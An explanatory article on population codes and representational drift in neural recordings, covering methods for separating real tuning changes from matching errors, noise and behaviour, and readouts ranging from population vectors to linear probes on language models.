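# Population codes and unstable neurons: how to identify what a distributed network represents

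## Single neurons, populations and what it means to represent something

A population code represents something, such as an animal's position or the tilt of a line, in the joint activity of many neurons. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers record from the brains of animals that are seeing, remembering or moving, and try to work out what the neurons represent. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, whose hidden neurons are numbers that a computer calculates from weighted sums of other numbers. The word "unit" refers to either kind of neuron.

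In several brain areas, single neurons gain, lose or change their responses over days and weeks while the animal continues to perform the same task equally well. The units of an artificial network also change as training adjusts its weights. These changes make it harder to identify what a network represents. Researchers have to decide whether to examine single units or the whole population, and what it would take for a representation to stay the same while the units change.

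### From one neuron to a point in space

An experimenter can measure how a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, responds to stripes at different tilts. The experimenter shows the animal each tilt many times, counts the neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another) each time, and averages the counts for that tilt. The averages, plotted against tilt, form the neuron's tuning curve. The curve might peak at 30 spikes per second for vertical stripes and fall smoothly on both sides to 5 for horizontal ones.

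This neuron alone can't identify the stimulus, because a rate of 18 fits a tilt to the left, an equal tilt to the right, or upright stripes that are faint. A second neuron, with its peak at 45 degrees to the right, helps distinguish these cases. It therefore makes sense to study the activity of all the units at one moment. The list of these activities, r = (r₁, r₂, …, r_N), is the activity vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, point out that describing activity this way can suggest new hypotheses, because a vector has a length as well as a direction. In the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the direction encodes which object the animal is looking at, and the length predicts how well the animal will remember it. Someone studying cells one at a time would be unlikely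 to try measuring the length, because it comes from adding up activity across all the neurons, including those that respond best to other objects.

*Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) uses two signals, y₁ and y₂, to show how individual signals can change while the value they jointly encode stays the same. A feature x is encoded in the sum y₁ + y₂. Suppose a stimulus evokes the activity (10, 10) on Monday and (14, 6) on Friday. One signal has risen by 40 per cent and the other has fallen by 40 per cent, but the sum is 20 on both days. When x changes, activity moves along the coding direction, (1, 1). Movement along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so that line is the null space of a readout that adds the two signals.

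A linear readout estimates a variable as w·r + b, where r is the activity of the units, w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. A change Δ in the activity has no effect on the estimate if w·Δ = 0, and the null space is the set of all such changes. With N units and k independent readouts, the changes that affect none of the readouts form a null space of N − k dimensions, which is nearly all of them when N is large. If the activity of 200 units changes in a random direction, on average only 1/200 of the squared size of the change falls along any given w. Rule and colleagues conclude that even random change would lie mostly in the null space, but the small remainder accumulates, and they expect that something has to correct it.

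A coding direction and the weights of a good readout need not coincide. Let y₁ = s + e and y₂ = e, where s is the variable of interest and e is noise that the two units share. Only y₁ moves when s moves, so the coding direction lies along the first axis. The best readout is y₁ − y₂, because the subtraction cancels the noise. The second unit has a perfectly flat tuning curve, and leaving it out makes the estimate worse. (Ebitz and Hayden find what they call coding dimensions by fitting a model that predicts the variable from the activity, and on their usage untuned neurons can contribute to the coding dimension itself.)

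### Two doctrines

Both descriptions fit the same recording. Neuroscientists have disagreed about which of them does the explaining.

The case for interpreting neurons one at a time grew out of the discovery of cells with very specific responses. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow found neurons in the frog that fire in response to particular visual stimuli (The Information Philosopher, *Horace Barlow*). Work by Jerome Lettvin's group on the frog's eye and by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the visual cortex followed within a few years. Such cells looked like feature detectors, each signalling a particular feature. Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* set out this approach in five "dogmas". The first holds that to understand nervous function one must look at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller. Another holds that the sensory system represents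 the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. If that is right, each active neuron carries a lot of information, and labelling neurons one by one is a sensible research programme. Parker and Newsome (1998) still stated as background that neurons are the "fundamental units of information processing within the brain", though they acknowledged that perceptual decisions might use the combined activity of groups.

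According to the population doctrine, a term that Ebitz and Hayden take from Saxena and Cunningham (2019), the fundamental unit of computation is the population. Earlier forms of the idea include Donald Hebb's work on cell assemblies in the 1940s and Apostolos Georgopoulos's population vectors in the 1980s. Ebitz and Hayden consider recording from more cells at once neither necessary nor sufficient for adopting this approach. Researchers who adopt it interpret a recording as a partial view of a single pattern that spans far more neurons than anyone has recorded, rather than as a collection of separate cells, as on the older view.

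The doctrines lead to different conclusions about the two signals that went from (10, 10) to (14, 6). Both signals changed, but the population still represents the same x. The population view looks better here, but it depends on a readout that adds the signals with equal weights, whereas a receiving neuron has synapses from particular cells, with particular strengths. If it receives only y₁, its input rises from 10 to 14. What counts as a "population" is also somewhat arbitrary. The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population* observes that electrodes record populations of a few hundred neurons, calcium imaging (which films neurons as they light up) up to a million, and functional MRI many millions, so the boundary often depends on the instrument rather than the brain.

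### Units that resist a label

Neurons that respond to several variables at once are the hardest case for the labelling programme. This property is called mixed selectivity, a term that *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) traces to work on the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports memory and planning. Mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables, and non-linear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The review reports that linear mixing appears only marginally in recordings.

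In the experiment behind much of this discussion, two monkeys memorised a sequence of two objects and then either recognised it or reproduced it with eye movements, while the experimenters recorded 237 prefrontal neurons. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to A or D in second place, but only in the recall task and only after C. It is hard to say what the second neuron represents. We can list the conditions that drive it, but testing a fifth object or a third task might lengthen the list, and the conditions have no obvious shared meaning. The experimenters then added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the two tasks. A decoder (a function that estimates a variable from neural activity) could still identify the task from the population's activity.

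A small invented example shows how that can be. Each neuron is either silent (0) or active (1).

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object C, recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object C, recall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object D, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object D, recall | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over objects, neurons 1 and 2 are each active half the time in either task, so neither is tuned to the task. Together they determine it, because they agree during recognition and differ during recall. But no threshold on a weighted sum of their activity can separate the two tasks. Adding neuron 3, a conjunctive neuron that responds to only one combination, makes this simple readout possible. The sum 1 − n₁ − n₂ + 2n₃ equals 1 in both recognition conditions and 0 in both recall conditions.

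The monkeys' neurons seem to work like this on a larger scale. The task had 24 conditions, which can be sorted into two groups in 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million. The analysts estimated that linear readouts could make all of these sortings when resampled neurons were added to the recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable allowed fewer than 2⁸, or 256. The number of possible sortings fell on trials where the monkeys made errors, which suggests that having many of them available matters to behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden are more cautious about this inference, because a classifier can also fail when responses are noisier, and some errors come from exploratory behaviour, which does raise the noise.

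A single hidden unit in an artificial network may also respond to several things that seem unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in activity space. Two units can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When two features are present together at that strength, the readout for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works if features seldom occur together, and is less accurate when they do.

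Superposition makes single units hard to label, but units can also be hard to label without it. For example, two units can represent two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and each could have had its own unit. Methods such as sparse autoencoders try to recover the underlying directions without relying on the units' own axes.

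### Drift, and the doubts about it

Representational drift is a gradual change in the set of units that carry a representation, or in those units' tuning, while behaviour stays stable. Mouse parietal cortex is a well-known case. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel stress in *Statistical learning and representational drift* that individual neurons change their tuning while the similarities between population activity patterns persist.

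*What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain*, in The Transmitter, reports that when several teams first described such changes nearly two decades earlier, many colleagues dismissed them as experimental error, suspecting that the electrodes had slipped and were picking up different cells, or that the analysis was faulty. These suspicions were reasonable, since a new cell under the electrode looks just like an old cell with new tuning. Methods that follow single neurons for months have since confirmed some of the early findings. At a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, five voted at the start that drift came largely from measurement artefacts or weak statistics, and by the end nobody definitely held that view. The vote is not evidence about neurons, though, and alternative explanations keep appearing. For example, *Changes in perceptual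 sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) found that people's gaze over repeated images shifts across weeks.

The participants at Janelia also disagreed about what the words meant. Rule and colleagues use "representation" for any neural activity that correlates with stimuli, actions or cognitive variables. By that definition, a change from (10, 10) to (14, 6) already counts as drift. Someone who uses "representation" only for what the rest of the brain reads out would first ask whether the change went outside the null space.

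### What "the network represents X" can mean

"The network represents X" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The weakest claim is that the network's activity contains information about X. A stronger claim is that a simple readout, usually a linear one, can extract that information. The strongest is that the network uses it.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the claim of presence an exact form. They call a neural response r sensitive to a feature s to the extent that

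I(s; r) / H(s)

is high. H(s), the entropy of s, measures how uncertain s is beforehand, and I(s; r), the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that r removes. Suppose that half of all apples are ripe, so that H(s) is 1 bit, and that a yes-or-no response matches ripeness nine times in ten, with errors equally likely either way. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the sensitivity is 0.53.

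Pohl and colleagues pair sensitivity with specificity, I(s; r) / H(r), which measures how much of the variation in the response the feature accounts for. Drift can lower specificity without changing sensitivity, because variation along y₁ − y₂ adds to H(r) but carries no information about x.

Information about a feature is easy to find in neural responses, but the finding can be misleading. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one green, a response to colour alone will score as a perfect response to ripeness. The experiment should therefore include ripe green apples and measure the information about ripeness with colour held fixed, which will be zero for a response to colour alone. Even a properly controlled measurement may reveal little about the area in question. Along a causal chain, processing can preserve or lose information about a feature but cannot add to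 it, so the early stages of vision contain at least as much information about what an object is as the later stages that depend on them. Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can already decode object category from early visual areas. The inferotemporal cortex is distinctive in the form of its code. Its populations are highly specific to category and invariant to incidental features such as orientation, so with the category held fixed, a change of orientation does not change the response.

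The claim about simple readouts needs separate treatment because neurons can contain information that no linear readout can recover. Neurons 1 and 2 in the table above contain the task in this way. A powerful enough decoder would recover it, but the decoder would then do a large part of the computation, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network has made the variable available to its own later stages.

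A simple readout can still find information that the network doesn't use. Activity may spread into an area that plays no part in the task, and a decoder will work there too. For example, researchers can decode the value of an option from many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden note that these signals may be by-products of the computations that produce a choice, and that other regions may not use them as values. Saying that the network uses information is a causal claim, and Pohl and colleagues argue that the strongest evidence for it comes from intervening on the activity itself. When experimenters stimulated neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area that share a preferred direction of motion, the animal's reports of what it saw shifted towards that direction. Recording alone could not have shown that these neurons affect the reports, because unrecorded activity might drive both.

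### Who does the reading

Drift complicates claims about readout because two different kinds of reader face it. One is an experimenter who returns to the same animal after a month and knows which stimulus was on the screen in every trial. If the old decoder fails, the experimenter fits a new one to the new activity. If the new decoder works, the information is present that day and a readout of that form can extract it.

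A downstream circuit in the brain receives spikes through its existing synapses and has no list of correct answers. If the upstream code moves out of the null space of those connections, Rule and colleagues argue, the downstream area must adjust either its connectivity or its own internal representations. Some signal has to guide the adjustment, and a reward after each correct trial could do so. Where no reward is available, they propose that connected regions predict one another's activity and use the prediction errors to stay consistent. When Rule and colleagues wrote, they knew of no work that had explored this idea for extensive predictions between brain regions.

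If a decoder works every day because an experimenter refits it every day, its success does not explain how the animal's own circuits read a code that changes. If the experimenter fits the decoder once and it later fails, the circuits may still cope, because they receive input from many neurons that the experimenter did not record and their synapses can change. In an artificial network, training adjusts the later layers together with the earlier ones, but it does not adjust a probe (the machine-learning name for a decoder). A probe that an engineer fits once and keeps using while colleagues train the model further therefore has to read a changing code, as a downstream circuit does, but it cannot adapt to the changes.

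## Check whether the neurons really changed

A neuron can seem to change its tuning when it hasn't. The software may have confused it with a neighbouring neuron, the average over a few noisy trials may have shifted by chance, or the mouse may have been drowsier on one day than the other. All of these lower the similarity between two days' recordings, just as a real change in tuning would. Researchers have to estimate how much of the drop these causes explain before they call the rest drift.

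### Following the same cells

Many weeks-long recordings use calcium imaging through a window over the brain, because the images show each cell's position and shape. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged V1 in mice once a week for five to seven weeks. They used blood vessels to align the view, corrected small shifts in software, and then inspected every candidate cell by eye in every session. Of 5,689 candidates, 4,143 passed their quality threshold, and the results held when they changed the threshold.

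Inspecting every cell by eye is harder with 100,000 cells. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on an algorithm in their preprint, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. For each cell in one session, it looks for candidates within 34.5 micrometres in another session, compares the outlines, and estimates the probability that each pair is the same neuron. It accepts pairs with a probability of 0.5 or higher, so a pair that barely passes is about as likely to be wrong as right. The algorithm matched roughly half the cells between any two sessions.

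The tuning curves of unrelated neurons have an average correlation of about zero, so if one match in ten is wrong, a true correlation of 0.8 will be measured as about 0.72. A constant error rate lowers every correlation between days by the same factor, but an error rate that grows with time, perhaps because the tissue slowly shifts, produces a steady decline that looks just like drift, so it helps to check whether matching gets worse as the sessions get further apart. In Peters and colleagues' data, the share of cells found in all of N sessions was close to 100/N per cent, whichever sessions they chose, which is some reassurance.

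A cell that can't be found on day 20 may have fallen silent or may have moved out of focus. Marks and Goard analysed only cells present in every session they compared. This avoids counting lost cells as changed, but it understates drift if some of them really did stop responding.

### The noise floor

Even with perfect matching, two measurements of an unchanged code differ. Researchers usually estimate the size of this difference, called the noise floor, by splitting the trials of one session into two random halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two averages. Suppose this split-half correlation is 0.8 on both Monday and Friday, and the correlation between the two days is 0.6. An unchanged code would only have reached 0.8 between the days, so the noise-corrected similarity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

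The division follows from a simple model in which each measured response is the true response plus independent noise. Noise then shrinks the correlation between two days by a known factor:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the split-half correlations on the two days. If Friday's recording had been poorer, with R₂ = 0.5, the factor would be √0.4, or 0.63, and the corrected similarity would be 0.95. Almost the whole drop would then be noise.

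The two correlations must also use the same amount of data. Each half contains only half the trials, so the comparison between days should use half-session averages too. Full-session averages are less noisy, so comparing them requires a higher ceiling, given by the standard formula 2R/(1 + R). This raises the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.89, and the corrected similarity becomes 0.6/0.89, or about 0.68.

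Marks and Goard's representational drift index is the within-session correlation minus the between-session correlation, divided by their sum. The example above gives 0.2/1.4 = 0.14. The index approaches 0 for a neuron that is stable across sessions and 1 for one that responds reliably within a session but not across sessions. As a control, they also computed the index using half of the first session's trials as the reference and the other half as the test.

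None of this works well for neurons that barely respond, since dividing by a split-half correlation of 0.1 turns small errors into large ones. Analysts therefore select neurons with clear tuning, but this selection can create apparent drift. Some neurons are selected on the first day partly by luck, and they will look less clearly tuned on the second day even if their tuning hasn't changed. Analysts can remove this bias by choosing neurons using half of the first day's trials and measuring them on the other half.

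Sessions should then be compared at equal gaps. Four weekly sessions give three pairs that are one week apart, two pairs two weeks apart and one pair three weeks apart. With gradual drift, the average similarity falls as the gap grows. One bad session lowers the similarity of every pair that includes it, whatever the gap. If tuning fluctuates around a fixed average, similarity falls at first and then levels off. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) uses "drift" only for changes that accumulate and do not revert. It also describes experiments in which more frequent visits to the same environment sped up drift in the hippocampus (a region important for memory and navigation), so the number of sessions in between matters as well as the number of days.

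### Mice in mazes

In the best-known parietal recordings, Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) imaged the posterior parietal cortex every day for weeks while mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and chose a turn according to a visual cue. Neurons faded in and out of the code for the maze at different rates. In *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026), Heiney, Józsa and colleagues reanalysed 617 of these neurons from four mice and found that those whose information about the maze overlapped most with that of other neurons tended to keep their tuning. A strongly tuned neuron might look stable only because it is easier to measure, so they included tuning strength as a separate predictor. For position in the maze, the overlap still predicted stability better than tuning strength did.

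Peters and colleagues looked for such changes across much of the upper surface of the cortex at once. A robot clamped to the mouse's head carries the microscope and moves along a fixed path through a figure-8 maze as the mouse pushes against it. The experimenters chose six of 15 mice for the quality of their fluorescent signal, and these six completed 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. The recordings cover more than 110,000 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex (which helps with navigation) and in the visual, somatosensory and motor cortices. The team divided the track into 36 stretches, averaged each neuron's activity in each stretch, and correlated the population's activity at the same stretch between sessions.

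The correlation was 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the first and last. An exponential curve fitted the decline better than a straight line or a power law:

ρ(Δt) = 0.505 × exp(−Δt / 9.5),

where Δt is the gap in sessions, which were about three and a half days apart. On this curve similarity halves roughly every 23 days. Adding a constant, to allow for a part of the code that never changes, did not improve the fit.

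These are raw correlations, without a within-session noise floor. The 0.505 at the front of the formula can serve as a substitute, because it is the curve's value at a gap of zero. Relative to that value, about a quarter of the original similarity remains after 13 sessions. The substitute doesn't capture any change that is complete before the next session, and using it assumes that every recording was equally good. If the signal became noisier over the seven weeks, some of that noise would appear as drift in the fit. The task also changed, with the reward on the left of the maze in sessions 1 to 10 and on the right from session 11. Every pair of sessions ten or more apart spans this switch, so the lowest correlations on the curve reflect both the passage of time and the new reward location.

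Peters and colleagues tested whether the mice's behaviour could explain the decline. The robot recorded position, speed, acceleration and the forces that the mouse applied, and the researchers measured the similarity of this behaviour between sessions in the same way as that of the neurons. For each stretch of the track, they fitted a line that predicted neural similarity from behavioural similarity, and subtracted the predicted part. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.4 and the behaviour in two sessions was 0.2 less similar than average, the correction adds 0.08 to the neural similarity of that pair. After the correction, the decline was only a little slower, with a time constant of 11.4 sessions instead of 9.5. Neural similarity also fell at about the same rate everywhere along the track, whereas behaviour changed a lot in some places and hardly at all in others, which also suggests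 that behaviour does not explain most of the decline. However, the regression can remove only the linear effects of what the robot measured, and the measurements did not include pupil size, a common index of arousal.

All four regions lost similarity at nearly the same rate, with time constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions. More surprisingly, they also deviated from their own curves together. When two sessions were less alike than expected in the visual cortex, they tended to be less alike than expected in the motor cortex too. These deviations correlated at 0.66 on average between regions, and still at 0.49 after Peters and colleagues removed the effect of behaviour and left out the first three sessions. They conclude that drift is coordinated across the cortex. But one microscope recorded all the regions, so a slightly blurred session would lower the similarity everywhere, and the change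 of reward side could do the same. They acknowledge that the test can't exclude recording quality or a cortex-wide change of state. A split-half correlation for each session would help, because a blurred recording would lower it too.

Peters and colleagues also tested how well an orthogonal transformation could describe the change. Such a transformation rotates or reflects a set of points without altering the distances or angles between them. Suppose one place in the maze evokes the activity (3, 0) in two neurons and another evokes (0, 3). If the neurons have swapped roles a month later, both have changed completely, but the two places are as far apart in activity space as before. Within each session, the researchers measured how similar the population's activity was for every pair of places. These similarities correlated at 0.96 between sessions. The orthogonal transformation that best mapped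 one session's activity onto another's raised the correlation between the sessions' activity from 0.33 to 0.98.

The 0.98 adds little to the finding that the table of similarities was stable, because the smallest error any such transformation can achieve depends only on how the places relate to one another within each session. The analysts also fitted and scored the transformation on the same 36 average patterns, in a space with far more axes than patterns, which made a high score easier to reach. When they scrambled the place labels, the best transformation still reached 0.50, higher than the real data scored before alignment. The results support the claim that relations between places survived while single neurons changed. Showing how well the rotation predicts anything new would require a test on data left out of the fit.

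### Behaviour that looks like drift

The most serious objection to drift is that a change in the animal's state can look like a change in its neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 4 spikes per second in response to a film clip, plus 3 more for each unit of arousal. If the animal's arousal rises from 1 to 2 between sessions, the rate goes from 7 to 10. The neuron's tuning to the film and to arousal hasn't changed, but an analyst who tracks only the film will record a change.

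Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, found this pattern in public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a large standardised survey of the mouse brain. The mice saw the same 30-second natural film in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses in V1 were less alike between the blocks than within them, which by itself looks like drift. But the drop was largest in the mice whose pupils had changed size the most, and responses stayed much the same in mice whose behaviour did. The hippocampus is an even clearer example, because its neurons had almost no reliable response to the film, and so hardly any code for it that could have drifted, yet the similarity of their activity fell between blocks in the same way. The change was mostly in their overall level of activity.

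Sadeh and Clopath also tested whether arousal scales the response to the film. If it did, the neurons that respond most reliably to the film should also vary most with pupil size. They found no such relation, which is consistent with arousal adding to the response, as in the example above. Researchers can account for these effects by comparing only trials with similar pupil size and running speed, or by fitting the effects of stimulus and behaviour together. But the recordings span hours, so we can't tell from them how much of the change over weeks has the same cause.

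Some internal states may not be visible in how an animal runs. In *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022) report that the hippocampal code for place degraded badly when mice lost interest in a virtual navigation task, even though they kept moving through the same environment.

Daniel Dombeck's group at Northwestern University tried to hold everything constant. In *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*, Simmons (2025) describes mice running on a treadmill surrounded by five screens, with white noise playing and a nose cone delivering pine-scented air. Of 391 place cells (hippocampal neurons that fire in a particular part of the environment) identified on the first day, 164, or 42 per cent, had the same place fields on the fifth. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 391 cells would have passed the same test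 twice on a single day. The group's paper, *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), reports stronger evidence, which is that differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour did not detectably change the rate of drift. If changes in behaviour explained the drift, it should slow down when behaviour becomes more uniform, and the group detected no such slowing.

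In the preprint *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which lies upstream of the hippocampal area CA1, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. Inhibiting an upstream area would not reduce errors in cell matching, so the result is a different kind of evidence that the neurons really changed. The researchers also found that the changes cluster around the transitions between episodes instead of building up continuously, which is hard to reconcile with treating drift as a smooth function of elapsed time.

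In the hippocampus, then, behaviour is unlikely to explain all of the drift. In the visual cortex, more depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) tracked each neuron's preferred orientation, the tilt to which it responds most, because running hardly affects this preference. They counted a change as significant only if each day's preference fell outside the other day's 95 per cent confidence interval. The median drift was about 0.3 degrees a day, or about 6 degrees over 20 days. Differences between running and resting trials within one session were too small to explain this drift, and removing the half of the changes most exposed to shifts in running or arousal had little effect on the result.

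### Neurons that keep their tuning

Six degrees in three weeks is not much, and researchers find even less drift in some animals and tasks. Van der Veldt and colleagues list bats on fixed flight routes, whose spatial tuning is exceptionally stable, and neurons in the face patches of monkeys (small regions that respond to faces), which can keep their preferences for months. Drift can also vary within one circuit. Zebra finches repeat a single learned song, and the premotor neurons that time it hardly drift during stereotyped performances but can drift more during undirected practice singing or after sleep.

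Stability in the motor system is common but not universal. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* cites studies in which the motor cortex kept its representations of learned movements over several days. Marks and Goard cite others in which single motor neurons changed while the ensemble remained stable. They also point out a bias in the older recordings. Experimenters who lower an electrode without seeing the cells will mostly record neurons that fire a lot, and these may be the stable ones. Consistent with this, Dombeck's group found that the more excitable place cells in the hippocampus drifted less.

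Marks and Goard provide the strongest evidence that a neuron's stability depends on the stimulus, because they tested the same neurons with two stimuli. In every session the mice saw moving stripes and then 30 repeats of a natural film. About a fifth of the neurons responded to both. In these neurons the tuning to stripes held steady over the weeks, while individual peaks in the response to the film appeared and disappeared, and the drift index was higher for the film at every interval between sessions. Errors in matching cells across sessions can't explain this, because they would make the responses to both stimuli appear to change. The film's continuous timing can't explain it either, because the difference remained when the experimenters cut the film into separate clips and showed the stripes without pauses. The effect was small or absent in three of the 12 mice.

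Behaviour is a more troublesome alternative explanation. In Sadeh and Clopath's data, pupil size and running changed more between blocks of natural films than between blocks of stripes, so responses to films could look less stable partly because films affect the animal differently. Marks and Goard rule out eye movements and response strength, which are only part of this explanation. Marks and Goard also report that 96 per cent of tuned neurons stayed within one step of their original preference, but their 12 orientations were at least 15 degrees apart, so a drift of 6 degrees would mostly fit within a single step. Their stable tuning is therefore compatible with the slow drift that Bauer and colleagues found.

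### What makes tuning change

One candidate is the turnover of synapses, which grow, shrink and disappear even without learning. On its own, this would slowly erase what the animal had learned, so something must counteract it. Bauer and colleagues tested the role of experience by fitting mice with goggles that let through contours of only one orientation. After four weeks, the neurons' preferences had moved towards that orientation, and they largely moved back once the goggles came off. The goggles changed the direction of the drift but barely affected its total amount. In their model, each synapse changes partly at random and partly by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The Hebbian part keeps preferences stable under normal vision, but shifts them towards the one visible orientation when the mice wear goggles.

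Drift might also be a side effect of learning other things. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025), a modelling study, proposes that storing a new memory in a limited set of synapses partly overwrites older ones, so the response to the same familiar input should change over time. If so, drift should be faster in mice that have more new experiences. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv tested this in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*. According to van der Veldt and colleagues, visits to new environments instead slowed the drift of the code for a familiar one. Overwriting may still occur, but it can't fully explain drift.

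Tuning may also shift without any change in the synapses. The preprint *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) simulates networks in which neurons inhibit one another and only their excitability (how readily they fire) varies. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less. They begin to fire for stimuli that it used to cover, and their tuning curves shift towards its preferred stimulus. A readout with fixed weights still recovers the input, because the neighbours make up for the missing spikes. In a larger simulation of 2,592 neurons, small day-to-day changes in excitability produced shifts in tuning similar in size to those seen in the mouse visual cortex.

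The two mechanisms produce different shifts in preference over long periods. Fixed synapses limit how far each neuron's preference can move, so the shifts eventually cluster around zero. When Haimerl and Machens let the synapses of a small network change with some noise, the shifts had no limit and eventually spread evenly over all orientations. Peters and colleagues' curve fits unlimited change better, because it heads towards zero with no sign of levelling off. However, its longest gaps span the change of reward side. Random changes in excitability would also not explain why the preferences of neurons in Bauer and colleagues' mice moved towards the one orientation the mice could see.

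## Read a variable from the whole population

A population may still carry the same variable even when its individual neurons have really changed their tuning. To test this, researchers fit a readout and check its estimates on trials left out of the fit. Three common kinds of readout differ in what they assume about tuning and noise.

### Choosing a readout

The population vector came out of work on the motor cortex. Many neurons there fire fastest when a monkey moves its arm in one preferred direction, and more slowly as the movement turns away from it:

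rᵢ = bᵢ + kᵢ cos θᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, bᵢ its average rate over all directions, kᵢ the strength of its tuning, and θᵢ the angle between the movement and the preferred direction. Such broad tuning means that no single neuron can identify the direction. The population vector takes an arrow of length one along each neuron's preferred direction, Cᵢ, stretches it by how far the neuron is above or below its average, and adds up the results:

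P = Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ.

*Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) described how 475 motor cortex cells could together determine the direction of a reach in three-dimensional space.

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, each with b = 20 and k = 10. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. The population vector is (17.3, 10), which points at exactly 30 degrees. If the recording includes a second neuron that prefers right, the vector becomes (26, 10) and points at 21 degrees, an error of 9 degrees even without noise. The method therefore suits populations with cosine-like tuning and evenly spread preferences.

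Linear regression avoids this problem by learning the weights from data. Given the activity rₜ and the true value xₜ on each trial t, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σₜ (xₜ − w·rₜ − b)² + λ|w|².

With the five neurons above and a small λ, regression gives lower weights to the three neurons on the left–right axis, and the bias disappears. The second term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. It is needed because, with 500 neurons and 200 trials, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training data perfectly, most of them by fitting noise. For example, if two neurons respond almost identically, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (50.5, −49.5) give nearly the same estimates, but the second pair multiplies any difference between their responses by 50. The penalty favours the first pair. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead sets many weights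 to zero, so the readout relies on few neurons.

Bayesian and maximum-likelihood decoders start from the tuning curves. Let fᵢ(s) be the number of spikes that neuron i fires on average when the variable has the value s. If the counts nᵢ vary independently around these averages with Poisson noise (random counts whose variance equals their mean), the log-likelihood of s is

L(s) = Σ [nᵢ log fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s)] + constant.

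A maximum-likelihood decoder picks the s with the highest L(s). A Bayesian decoder adds the logarithm of the prior probability of s to L(s), and returns a probability for every possible value. Suppose neuron A fires 8 spikes on average in the left arm of a maze and 2 in the right, and neuron B fires 2 in the left and 4 in the right. On one visit, A fires 5 spikes and B fires 3. These counts are 2.3 times as likely in the left arm, so the maximum-likelihood decoder picks the left arm. But if the mouse spends 80 per cent of its time in the right arm, the Bayesian decoder gives the right arm a probability of 0.63.

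These decoders suit place cells, whose firing rises and falls along a track, and they can work with few trials because the analyst estimates each tuning curve separately. They assume, however, that noise is independent across neurons. If neurons share noise, the decoder counts one chance fluctuation as several pieces of evidence, and its estimates are overconfident.

A linear probe on a language model is the same procedure as a linear readout from a brain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For each word in a sentence, the probe takes the activity vector h of one layer and computes softmax(Ah + b), where A holds one row of weights for each of 45 grammatical tags and the softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Unlike a brain, the model produces the same activity every time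 it processes the same sentence, so the variability the probe must handle comes from the different words and contexts that share a tag.

### How much a population can tell

A neuron's response varies even when the stimulus doesn't, so there is a limit to how well any readout can do. For linear readouts, the limit follows from the linear Fisher information,

I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′,

where f′ lists the slopes of the tuning curves at the current value of the stimulus and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. An unbiased linear readout can't have a variance below 1/I. One neuron whose rate changes by 1 spike per degree, with a noise variance of 1, gives I = 1, so the best readout has a typical error of 1 degree. A second, independent neuron of the same kind raises I to 2 and lowers the error to 0.71 degrees.

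Neurons are rarely independent. If two neurons both fire more than usual on some repeats of a stimulus and both fire less on others, they have a positive noise correlation. A signal correlation measures how similar their tuning curves are. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) puts average noise correlations in the cortex between 0.01 and 0.2.

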